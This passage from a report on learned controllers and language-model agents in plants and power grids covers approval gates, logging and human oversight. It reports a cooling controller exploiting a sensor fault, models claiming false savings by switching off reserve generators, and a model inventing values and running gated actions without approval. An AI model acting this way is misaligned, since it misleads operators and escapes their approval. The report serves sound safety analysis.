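where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α, which the team set to 1, controls the safety margin. Take a limit of 45°F on the water leaving the plant. If the predictions average 44.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum is 44.7 and the candidate stays in. If the standard deviation is 1.1, the sum is 45.3 and the software discards it, even though the average prediction is the same.

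The margin therefore grows where the networks disagree, which is usually where data are scarce. But it does not guarantee that the plant will stay within the limit. If prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a candidate exactly at the edge would still break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. The ten networks can also all be wrong at once, as can ERCOT's seven averaged forecasts.

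The software usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising action whose effect was uncertain. As a compromise, the team allowed these experiments only among actions that had already passed both sets of limits.

The controller handed the plant back to the old fixed algorithm when no candidate passed, or if a reading exceeded its limit by more than a set tolerance. A person then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

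Another approach is to put limits into the training objective. Zhan and colleagues assigned a penalty to each violation of load, pressure or temperature requirements, and trained the policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected total penalty below a threshold. They used Lagrangian relaxation, in which a multiplier on the penalty rises during training when the total is above the threshold and falls when it is below. Because this method controls only the expected total, a policy can meet a limit on average pressure violations even if it keeps pressure well within requirements for 99 hours and far outside them for one.

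*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) classes a limit as soft when the control method encourages compliance without ensuring it. Other methods can enforce hard limits by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one before it reaches the equipment. They usually need an accurate model of the plant to tell which actions are unsafe, so their guarantees may not hold on the real plant. Some researchers call this correction step a "safety layer", but it is part of the controller's software and can fail along with it, unlike an interlock with its own sensor and valve.

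### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest-running case is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. Yokogawa, the plant's automation supplier, developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and had already tried it on a training rig with three water tanks.

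The column needs a steady liquid level for good product quality, and it should use as much waste heat as possible to reduce its need for steam. These aims conflict, and rain or snow can upset the balance quickly. Attempts to automate the job with conventional methods had failed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. According to Sakura, the company looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had useful data and a clear aim, and would make a noticeable difference to quality and energy use. It did not want to replace PID loops that already worked well.

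The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the model on it. They then checked the model against past data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and against live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

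For the next six months, the model only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 chances to compare the model's choice with their own.

On 17 January 2022 the companies let the model set both valves directly, and it did so for 35 days. The companies report that in this time no operator took over and the column made no product outside its specification. Rule-based limits restricted what the model could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the model and return to normal operation.

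In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators during the 35 days asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them nervous. They called even though they already had the means to stop it. An operator who is unsure whether an odd valve movement is a mistake or an improvement may want someone else to share the decision. No operator took over manually, but that depended partly on how colleagues answered those calls.

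After a maintenance shutdown, the model went back into service for about a year. Outside temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation throughout and 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. The baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's total. The two companies then made the arrangement permanent. By 2026, according to Sakura, the model had run for more than four years without a problem of its own, but four years of operation is weak evidence about very rare events.

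Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same model stayed in use after the shutdown, which matters for judging model drift. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a strength. The later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. If the second account is right, the year of stable operation is weaker evidence of how well an unchanged model copes with a changed plant.

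All of these figures come from the supplier and its customer. The steam saving is measured against a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, which leaves more room for improvement than a good automatic controller would. Staff told Yokogawa that the model can operate both valves at once, which a human cannot do. The model keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and staff hope to reach 2 per cent.

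### The cooling experiments

The experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, used a tougher baseline and a better design. Luo and colleagues controlled the chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Neither site is critical infrastructure, but in their published account the researchers are unusually frank about what went wrong.

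The learned controller replaced the fixed algorithm that normally chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. The existing local controllers applied the learned controller's settings, so it didn't move valves itself.

The team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site, because weather and occupancy affect energy use so heavily that a simple before-and-after comparison would have meant little. It left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept plant readings within their limits about as often as the old controller, which Trane had tuned before the test.

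Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment ran near full capacity, so the controller had fewer choices.

The difficulties took up much of the team's time:

- **Writing down the limits.** Building managers could look at a situation and tell whether it was acceptable, but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too.
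- **Testing the model.** A low prediction error had hidden the fact that the model ignored its actions. The engineers therefore wrote dozens of tests from their knowledge of the equipment. At a low load, for example, two chillers use more energy than one, and the model's prediction had to change accordingly when a test switched one off.
- **Slow effects.** A chiller must not start and stop more than once in two hours, but the model looked only 15 minutes ahead. The team gave the choice of how many chillers to run to hand-written rules.
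- **Unreliable sensors.** Some readings were missing, stuck or in the wrong units, and others drifted over months.

The controller learned to save energy by exploiting one of these sensor faults. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, so the controller set that chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F, exactly the limit. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit, until retraining or a handback to the old controller corrected it. A maintenance crew would have no reason to expect that fixing a sensor could cause a violation.

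Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

Google's AI system for cooling its data centres advised operators before it controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that in 2016 the system made recommendations and operators carried them out. The operators learned some useful practices from it, but found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. Two years later the system acted directly. Google reported that the system's improvement over past performance rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent after nine months.

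Rawat does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because its public description would also fit a controller that predicts the effects of actions and picks the best one. The distinction hardly matters to the people in the data centre, because either kind of controller uses a learned model to control the equipment without their approval.

### Power stations and waterworks

A controller described as "deployed" does not always run in a closed loop. Su and colleagues list four Chinese coal plants among the real-world uses of reinforcement learning, but in the trials that Zhan and colleagues describe, the system displayed recommendations and human operators adjusted the boiler. The trials lasted 60 to 90 minutes. At one station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent at three levels of output. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a per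 cent would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year, but such short before-and-after comparisons can't show that the gain would last that long.

The gas turbines in Dubai are closer to full closed-loop control. Siemens Energy built their controller with the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA). Power Progress describes two modules. One uses a physical simulation to estimate the turbine's inlet temperature, which is too high to measure directly, and recovers power lost as the turbine ages. The other uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to keep emissions low and combustion stable. DEWA's *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026) reports real-time autonomous control on 14 turbines and a gain of 28.9 megawatts, or about 2 megawatts each. Since the first module recovers lost power, most of that gain probably comes from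 the simulation, not the learned policy. DEWA is now extending the approach to the whole plant with closed-loop controllers based on AI and simulation, according to Dubai Media Office's *DEWA and Siemens Energy launch phase two of AI Plant Intelligent Controller*.

The clearest cases in water treatment are in South Korea, and they show that a learned controller doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. K-water, the national water company, uses models such as collections of decision trees, trained on one to three years of plant data. Slides from K-water (2025) show such models controlling all eight processes of a treatment plant, including chemical dosing, filtration and ozone treatment. Every one to five minutes, the software makes new predictions and sets valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports that the pilot at the Hwaseong plant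 was completed in April 2022.

Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the plant cut electricity use by 10 per cent and chemical use by 14 per cent, and raised labour efficiency by 78 per cent. If the last figure means output per hour of work, the same output now takes 44 per cent fewer hours. That would be a far bigger change than the other two and would affect how many people are on site when the software fails.

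Two other Korean operators have automated single steps. At the Wolpyeong plant in Daejeon, the city's waterworks uses AI to dose coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. The system monitors the water's cloudiness, acidity and temperature, and was due to be in full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Like Google, SK ecoplant, which runs wastewater works, moved from software that suggests settings to software that applies them. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that the blowers used about 37 per cent less energy in the company's own test at a works with a capacity of 70,000 cubic metres a day.

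### Who can stop the controller, and what is left if they do

The three best-described closed-loop systems have similar protections on paper.

| | Yokkaichi column | Commercial cooling | Google data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller sets | Two valves | Setpoints, and which equipment runs | Cooling equipment settings |
| Who or what can stop it | Operators | Building operator, Trane, DeepMind's team, or software after a violation | Operators, or software after a violation |
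| What stays active beneath it | Alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown | Local controllers and the building system's safety checks | Local control system, which checks each action against its own limits |
| What takes over | Operators setting valves by hand | The old fixed algorithm | On-site rules |
| What people do now | Watch, and help refine the model | Switch it on, revise limits, fix data | Supervise, and set its operating limits |

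The main difference is in the row on what takes over. In the cooling systems, a fixed algorithm resumes control, and it had already run the plant every second day during the experiments. At Yokkaichi, no automatic controller had managed these two valves before the model. "Normal operation" there means that operators go back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, a job the model has done since 2022. The plant's fallback therefore depends on a skill that its operators now have little chance to practise.

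Yokogawa reported that the column needed only monitoring during the 35-day test. Staff say that their workload and stress have fallen, and that they have learned new techniques from watching the model. They could judge the model's choices because they had done the job by hand for years and had six months to study those choices. A new recruit who has only watched the model will find it harder to tell a clever valve movement from a bad one.

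Much of the remaining work has moved to engineers, who have to write the limits, notice when a sensor has drifted, and decide whether a retrained model is fit to use. In the cooling experiments, DeepMind, Google and Trane staff worked closely with the building managers to do this, while the model retrained daily. At Yokkaichi, JSR judged safety and supplied knowledge of the process, and Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. The building managers and plant operators could not easily have done the specialists' work alone.

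### Faster and wider systems

These processes all have many sensors and change slowly enough for a decision every 1 to 15 minutes. A bad decision at Yokkaichi would probably show up first as a drifting level or wasted steam, and an operator would have time to act. Choosing such processes is sensible engineering, but it means that the good results come from the places where they were most likely. Su and colleagues conclude that power-system uses so far have been in low-risk, small-scale settings.

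A controller that must act very quickly loses several of the protections. Luo and colleagues allowed their software up to a minute to make each decision, but some emergency controls on a power grid must respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds. A trained policy can produce an action that quickly, but checking it against many limits may take too long, and no operator could step in. Su and colleagues consider reinforcement learning unsuitable for protective relays, which must respond within milliseconds to any fault anywhere. Training cannot cover every fault, and fixed logic already works for this task.

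Giving one controller more equipment to run causes a different problem, because the possible combinations of settings multiply. With only four values for each continuous setting, the 12 settings of one chiller plant gave about 10 million combinations before the limits reduced them. Controlling two such plants jointly would square that number, to about 100 trillion. Engineers have modelled the grid of eastern North America with more than 60,000 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. Methods that do not search through combinations avoid some of this problem. Engineers can also divide a grid among many learned controllers, but each controller's actions then change the conditions that the others were trained on, and no controller receives data from the whole grid.

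The column at Yokkaichi also stays the same from day to day, apart from maintenance, whereas a grid's layout changes whenever a line trips or a crew takes one out of service. NESO's review found that learned models are fragile under this kind of change. Good decisions matter most in the least familiar conditions, such as extreme weather, where data is scarcest.

A utility could reasonably conclude from these cases that a learned controller might save energy on another slow process with good sensors, such as wastewater aeration. The cases offer much less support for letting one control a regional grid. Su and colleagues suggest starting with buildings and microgrids, then moving to regional grids, and only later to critical tasks such as restoring power after a blackout. For core grid dispatch, they still prefer conventional optimisation because it gives firmer assurance that the grid will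 stay within its limits.

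## What changes when language models and agents enter the control room?

A learned controller has fixed inputs and outputs, such as a tank level and a pump speed. A language model takes in and produces free text, so engineers can't test every question an operator might ask. Grid companies are trying these models mainly on work that involves a lot of reading, such as alarms, outage requests and procedures. NERC's reliability standards alone run to 1,926 pages, according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), and operators must also follow regional rules and company manuals.

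### How an assistant answers a question

A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text in its prompt, based on patterns in its training data. It has no direct access to the grid's current state, so other software has to supply that information.

Retrieval supplies the model with relevant documents. The software splits procedures and past records into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an operator asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to it and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from the company's procedure and cite it, though it may still be wrong if the search missed a page containing an exception.

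Tools supply live data and calculations. The model writes a short structured request with a tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. One such tool, a power-flow solver, calculates the voltages and line loadings for a given pattern of generation and demand. For larger jobs, an orchestrator divides the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

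Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe a prototype that runs on a model of the Greek transmission grid. Suppose an operator asks whether losing a certain line at 6 pm would push any voltage outside its limits:

1. The model proposes a tool, the line-outage simulation, with the line and the hour as inputs.
2. A layer of fixed code checks the proposal. The tool must be one of nine on an approved list, the inputs must be valid, and the whole request may take no more than five steps.
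3. This simulation is on the list of actions that need approval, so the code stops and asks the operator. An approval works once, for that tool and those inputs, and expires after five minutes.
4. The solver runs the simulation.
5. The code reduces the output to a few numbered facts. F1 might be a voltage of 1.07 times the normal value at bus 5, where the limit is 1.05.
6. The model writes an answer that refers to F1, and the code fills in the value. If the model writes a number of its own, the code discards the text and shows a plain summary of the results.

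The Greek prototype stops at the analysis, but GridDebugAgent, a research system in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), also proposes and tests a remedy. In one example, it disconnects a line in a simulated grid, finds that the voltage is too high at two buses, lowers generator setpoints, and runs the power flow again to confirm that no violations remain. An operator who receives this recommendation knows that it has worked at least once in simulation.

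That check does not test the simulator's data, so every number in an answer can match the solver's output and still be wrong about the real grid. For example, the Greek prototype sets up a given hour by dividing the measured national demand equally among the 20 loads in its model, so each gets 5 per cent whether it represents a large city or a rural district.

### California's outage reviews

The best-documented production system is at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power stations and lines send CAISO a request before they take equipment out of service. Staff check that the request is complete, compare it with other records, and study how the outage would affect the grid and the market. Mistakes matter because later studies and real-time operations rely on the same information.

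CAISO began a pilot in 2025 with its software supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI). According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI first met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked. From July, operators tested four agents one at a time, because errors are easier to find in a single agent than in a whole system. One agent picks out keywords from the free-text notes on a request, and another searches for similar past outages.

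In CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan give the example of asking the tool which maintenance requests could limit Path 66, a major transmission route, the next day. The answer would cite past requests, operating procedures and public price data. They describe the tool as advisory and say that operators make the final decision. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot.

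*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the system, called Genie, has since gone into production. The article, by Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, covers a 2026 conference panel at which Gopinathan presented CAISO's work. More than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive each day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes around 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages.

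Genie now analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anything unusual before the reviewers start work. A second agent answers questions about procedures and past outages, with citations. A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff as conditions change. Looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes. Reviewers can see the evidence for each recommendation, and they still make the decision.

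Genie processes 500 requests in eight minutes, less than a second each, but that speed doesn't measure how much time it saves CAISO's staff. Khuhro does not report how many of the original 40 hours of review remain, which would be more useful. Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. If reviewers still spend that long on every request, Genie may improve their decisions but saves no time. Most of any saving has to come from quicker lookups and from spending less time on requests that Genie has not marked.

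The risk therefore depends on how often Genie fails to mark a bad request, and Khuhro reports no figure for this either. When someone asked the panel how to test for missed events, the answer was to compare the software with classical methods for each use and to keep people as a second check.

If Genie fails, staff can go back to reading the requests themselves. This would take five people a full eight-hour shift each, so the fallback works only if CAISO keeps enough staff who know how to do this. Genie runs in OATI's data centres, which already held CAISO's outage data, so an OATI failure could cut off access to both Genie and the outage data.

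### Prototypes at the laboratories

eGridGPT is a project of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL. Its first case study in 2024 was modest. A small language model matched equipment names in the operators' network model with the different names that planners used for the same equipment, and a simulation with the converted model closely reproduced a recorded event. Choi and colleagues kept a person in the final decision because the system was neither legally accountable nor able to carry out its own suggestions.

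The project's newer alarm tool goes further by proposing actions for the operator to approve or reject with a Y or N. In an example that Kroposki presents, it detects that measurements from many substations have stopped and proposes restarting the data link. It then proposes re-running a power flow because lines are overloading, and redispatching generators because frequency is falling. Wrongly approving either of the first two actions would probably do little harm, but wrongly approving the third could change what power stations produce during an emergency.

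At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Anderson's team is working on the data that agents need. Khuhro reports that the agents look for overloads and voltage violations, check generator setpoints, and re-run the contingency analysis with their recommended action included. This analysis tests whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or generator. PNNL found that language models sometimes refer to types of data that do not exist, or write a database query in the wrong language. Its remedy is to store all grid data in one standard vocabulary, the Common Information Model.

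The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, has an alarm assistant, aLLarMa, and a study assistant, Raphson. Slides from EPRI (2026) show aLLarMa answering plain-English questions about alarms and giving longer explanations to novices than to experts. A recent update lets it suggest basic actions. Raphson writes a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then has several agents run simulations and draft the report.

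| System | Status in 2026 | Closest it comes to equipment |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO's Genie | Production | Advises on requests to take equipment out of service |
| eGridGPT alarm tool | Prototype | Proposes a generator redispatch for the operator to approve |
| PNNL agents | Research | Test a remedy in a solver |
| aLLarMa | Public demonstration | Suggests basic actions |
| Raphson | Research and development | Runs planning and protection studies |
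| Greek prototype | Research | Runs simulations and forecasts after approval |

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists validation and certification among the obstacles to wider use. In June 2026, Choi was still asking how certification rules written for human operators would apply to an AI system. The paper also lists confidentiality agreements, which keep most grid data from people who could train a model on it.

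### Failures that earlier models did not have

Language models can make errors that demand forecasts can't, such as citing a procedure that doesn't exist. To measure how often their model invented things, Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer of fixed code and kept the model and tools. Without that layer, the tools' results supported every number in only 107 of 273 answers. The model made up values in all 30 runs where the data was missing. It also ran all 45 requests that needed approval without getting it. The model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, is small, and a stronger one would probably invent less.

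With the layer in place, all 199 comparable answers had supported numbers. Fixed code can control which numbers reach the operator, but the model still writes the sentences around them. If an answer correctly reports a voltage of 1.07 and attributes it to a wind farm, the code checks the voltage but not the explanation that a wind farm caused it. The Greek results therefore don't support a claim as broad as EPRI's, that aLLarMa's guardrails eliminate hallucinations (invented facts).

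An explanation can also accurately describe the wrong calculation. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, gave four models identical instructions and a set of solvers for a synthetic 200-bus grid. In one trick task, the models had to cut costs by adjusting generators' output, although the existing output levels already had the lowest cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 36.9 and 34.9 per cent because they had switched some generators off instead.

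The grid had a lot of spare capacity running, and the model saved money in the simulator by turning off some of this reserve. An operator who read only the headline figure would mistakenly think that the model had found a better dispatch.

Unlike a fixed algorithm, a language model can also give different answers to the same question. Many models choose their words with some deliberate randomness, and small differences can remain even with the randomness turned off, so Mylonas and colleagues ran each task several times. An operator who asks twice during an incident, in slightly different words, may get two different recommendations.

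Asking several models and accepting the answers they agree on helps only partly. Konjicija and Peleš also asked four models for the most critical single-line outages. All four identified the outage that raised costs the most, by 21.6 per cent. Three found an outage that left no workable way to run the grid, but all four missed another such outage. A short program that tested every branch in turn would have found both.

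Stale data was a problem before language models, but a fluent answer can hide it. If an agent retrieves last year's switching procedure, or a line status from before the last switching operation, it may reason correctly and still give dangerous advice. PNNL warns that old or poorly managed data can lead to invalid answers and possibly cascading failures. The Greek prototype gives no answer if more than half of the expected measurements are missing. This kind of check would catch a dead sensor, but probably not one stuck at a plausible value, like the sensor on the town's water tank.

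Finally, a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant, which can change some of the answers even though the screen looks the same and the utility has changed nothing. The Greek study indicates how much this could matter. The team ran four models with the same instructions, and success on ordinary tasks ranged from 87.1 to 92.5 per cent. The smallest model, which the team had used to develop the instructions, did best. Replacing it with the weakest of the three larger models would have meant 10 more failures in 186 runs.

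A utility can prevent unannounced changes to a model by running a fixed copy on its own computers, which both eGridGPT and aLLarMa allow. With a hosted model, the utility would need advance notice of updates and a standard set of questions to rerun after each one. Even a fixed model can behave differently over time if it has a memory. Raphson keeps notes on what it learned in earlier sessions, so it may carry out the same study differently in June than in May.

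### How agents do on grid tasks

Results vary greatly with the type of task. *PowerDAG* (2026) tested an agent on 150 queries about distribution grids, the local networks that deliver power to customers. The agent completed 98 per cent of them on the first try with GPT-5.5 and 93 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough for a utility to run itself. The system retrieves examples of similar workflows and checks that each tool's prerequisites are in place. Without that check, a tool can fail silently when an earlier step is missing, and the agent carries on.

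Searching for unknown dangers is harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) had agents search for the most damaging pairs of simultaneous outages on a 39-bus test grid. The grid's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs, and each agent could test only 80. An agent's score was the share of the 20 worst pairs that it both tested and reported.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs |
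|---|---|
| Test the pairs that already carry the most power | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

Every model could use the simple rule at the top as a tool. GPT-5.5 could have scored 52 per cent by asking for the rule's ranking and testing the first 80 pairs. Its results varied widely across eight versions of the same grid. Command-R found 13 per cent of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report. None of the language models tried to reduce the damage by adjusting generators, although they had a tool for that too.

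The benchmark also penalises "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent leaves out a dangerous case or reports it without testing it. This makes sense for a control room, where an operator can check a false alarm but has no reason to investigate an outage that the report never mentions.

EPRI found a similar gap between familiar and open-ended work. In its tests, cited in *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), leading models answered 83 to 86 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the power sector correctly, but scored about 27 points lower on open-ended technical questions. Stronger models released since these tests would probably score higher. A utility would still benefit from comparing any agent with the simplest rule that does the same job.

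The Greek prototype completed 93.7 per cent of 590 runs, on tasks that included missing data, failing services and deliberate attempts to mislead it. It broke none of its four rules: use only approved tools, stay within the step limit, take no gated action without approval, and show only numbers that come from the tools. A system that broke a rule in one run out of 200 on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of breaking none in 590, so the result doesn't rule out violations at that rate. Fixed code that an engineer can read enforces the rules, which is a better reason for confidence than the test result.

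The tests provided less evidence about the person who approves, because test software played the operator and approved every proposal. In 3 of 60 approval runs, the model proposed simulating one line outage when the request was for two. The gate worked correctly each time by holding the proposal until it was approved, but a human operator would have had to notice that the second line was missing to catch the error.

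### Reconstructing what an agent did

Suppose that a line overloads in March, and investigators want to know why an assistant found no problem with a nearby outage when staff reviewed it in January. They need to reconstruct what the assistant read, what it did and why. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not do this.

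The first two parts are mainly a matter of keeping the right records. The Greek prototype saves every tool request, including blocked ones, with its inputs, raw results, approvals and final answer. Its evaluators used these records to check the rules, and did not rely on the model's description of its own actions. For the March investigation, a log would need to hold:

- the operator's question and everything else in the prompt, including standing instructions, earlier conversation, stored memories and retrieved passages with their document versions
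- the exact version of the model, its randomness setting, and the versions of the tools and network model
- every tool request and result, with the time at which the underlying data was measured
- messages between agents, if there are several
- the answer as it appeared on the screen, who approved or rejected it, and what that person then did in the control system

The last item is easy to overlook because the approval and the switching usually happen in different software. Without a common clock and reference number, investigators could have a complete record of the advice and still not know whether anyone followed it.

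The reason for the advice is harder to recover. A model can write an explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe what determined the answer. Investigators could instead rerun the saved prompt with one thing changed. If removing a passage reverses the recommendation in most of 20 runs, that passage probably mattered. This works only if the January model still exists. A utility that rents its model would need the supplier to keep old versions for as long as investigators might need them.

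EPRI lists decision auditing among Raphson's core objectives, and OATI describes Genie's answers as traceable. A reviewer can use citations to check an answer the same day, but someone investigating it two months later needs the full log.

### How far agents act today

None of the grid systems described here opens a circuit breaker or changes a setpoint on a live grid by itself. They do paperwork, run studies and give advice. Other new projects are similar. Slides from the utility Southern California Edison (SCE) describe Orca, an assistant that will first help the staff who run the grid's telecommunications find information. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is also funding tools to support operators in real time.

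Researchers have given language models more direct control outside the power grid. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes one experiment in which language-model agents read sensors and adjusted actuators to regulate an industrial temperature, and another in which a model ran a building's heating and cooling. Both processes are slow, like those that learned controllers have handled well. CISA and its partner agencies warn against using language models for any safety decisions.

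Software that only gives advice can still affect equipment. If a reviewer approves an outage because Genie marked nothing unusual, a line goes out of service. The reviewer still makes the decision, but has perhaps three minutes to check a request that the software has already cleared.

Moving from advice to action could also take only a small technical change. In the Greek prototype, a list records whether each tool has side effects and whether it may run automatically. If a future version had a tool for switching lines, a single edit to that list could let the tool run without the operator's approval. A utility would need to control who can make that edit at least as carefully as who can approve a switching action.

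## Can a person supervise a controller that is faster and usually right?

In most of the systems described so far, a person either approves the controller's actions or can stop it. Some laws also require this kind of supervision. It protects a plant only if people can do the job, and psychologists and accident investigators were studying how well people do it long before companies put learned models in control rooms.

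### What a supervisor needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and list what each requires. For an operator in a control room, the requirements come down to five:

- seeing the true state of the plant, or at least enough of it to reveal a mistake
- noticing the mistake among everything else on the screens
- knowing what it means and what to do about it
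- having the authority to act, and being willing to use it
- having enough time

Oversight fails if any one of these is missing. In the example of the town's water tank, the level sensor is stuck at 1.9 metres while the tank fills. An operator who has only that sensor can't see the problem, and one with a camera on the tank may be looking at another screen. A new recruit may notice the water near the rim but not know which valve to close, or may want a manager's permission first. If the valve has no remote control, someone has to drive to it.

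Operators need more than a stop button to have authority over a controller. The operators at Yokkaichi had the means to stop the model but still telephoned to ask whether they could. Gaube and colleagues therefore count willingness to intervene as part of an operator's capability. They also warn against making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This does little for safety and exposes that person to blame when harm occurs.

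The difficulty of supervising a controller depends on what the company expects the person to do. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person must find a wrong output while the system appears to be working. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An operator who can manage a handover after a clear alarm may still be poor at finding a plausible error, so a company that has tested only the handover can't assume that its operators will achieve the other two aims.

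### How much time there is

The time condition is simple to write down:

time to detect + diagnose + decide + act < time to harm

Suppose the tank has 30 cubic metres free when a separate high-level alarm goes off, and water is flowing in 60 cubic metres an hour faster than it flows out. The tank will overflow in 30 minutes. If an operator takes 2 minutes to answer the alarm, 10 to work out that the main sensor is stuck, 3 to decide what to do and 5 to close the valve remotely, there are 10 minutes to spare. If a technician has to drive 25 minutes to the valve instead, the response takes 40 minutes and the tank overflows for 10 minutes.

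A better controller can leave the operator less time to respond. To use cheap electricity at night, a learned controller might keep a tank fuller than the operators used to, leaving only 15 cubic metres free. The level stays within its permitted range, but the operator now has 15 minutes for a response that takes 20.

On a power grid the margin can be far smaller. When generation is suddenly lost, the initial fall in frequency is approximately

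rate = (share of generation lost × normal frequency) ÷ (2 × H)

where H, the inertia constant, is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines divided by their capacity. An H of 4 seconds means that the machines hold as much energy as they would produce in 4 seconds at full output. If a 50-hertz grid loses 5 per cent of its generation, the rate is 0.05 × 50 ÷ 8, or about 0.31 hertz a second. Frequency would reach 49 hertz in about 3 seconds if nothing responded.

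An operator could do little in 3 seconds beyond noticing the number, so governors and under-frequency relays took over such decisions long ago. People still supervise these devices, in advance by choosing and testing the settings, and afterwards by studying what happened. A learned controller that acts in seconds would need the same supervision, which is harder because it has no list of settings to read.

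Gaube and colleagues similarly conclude that real-time supervision may be infeasible in systems where many AI agents interact, so the limits have to be in place before deployment. For slower systems, a company can measure whether its operators are fast enough. In *SoK*, a review mainly of security risks, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI in critical infrastructure partly by the time from detection to containment. A waterworks could run a drill with a simulated stuck sensor, time the response from the moment the fault begins, and compare the result with the 30 minutes, or the 15.

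### What people do when the automation is usually right

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

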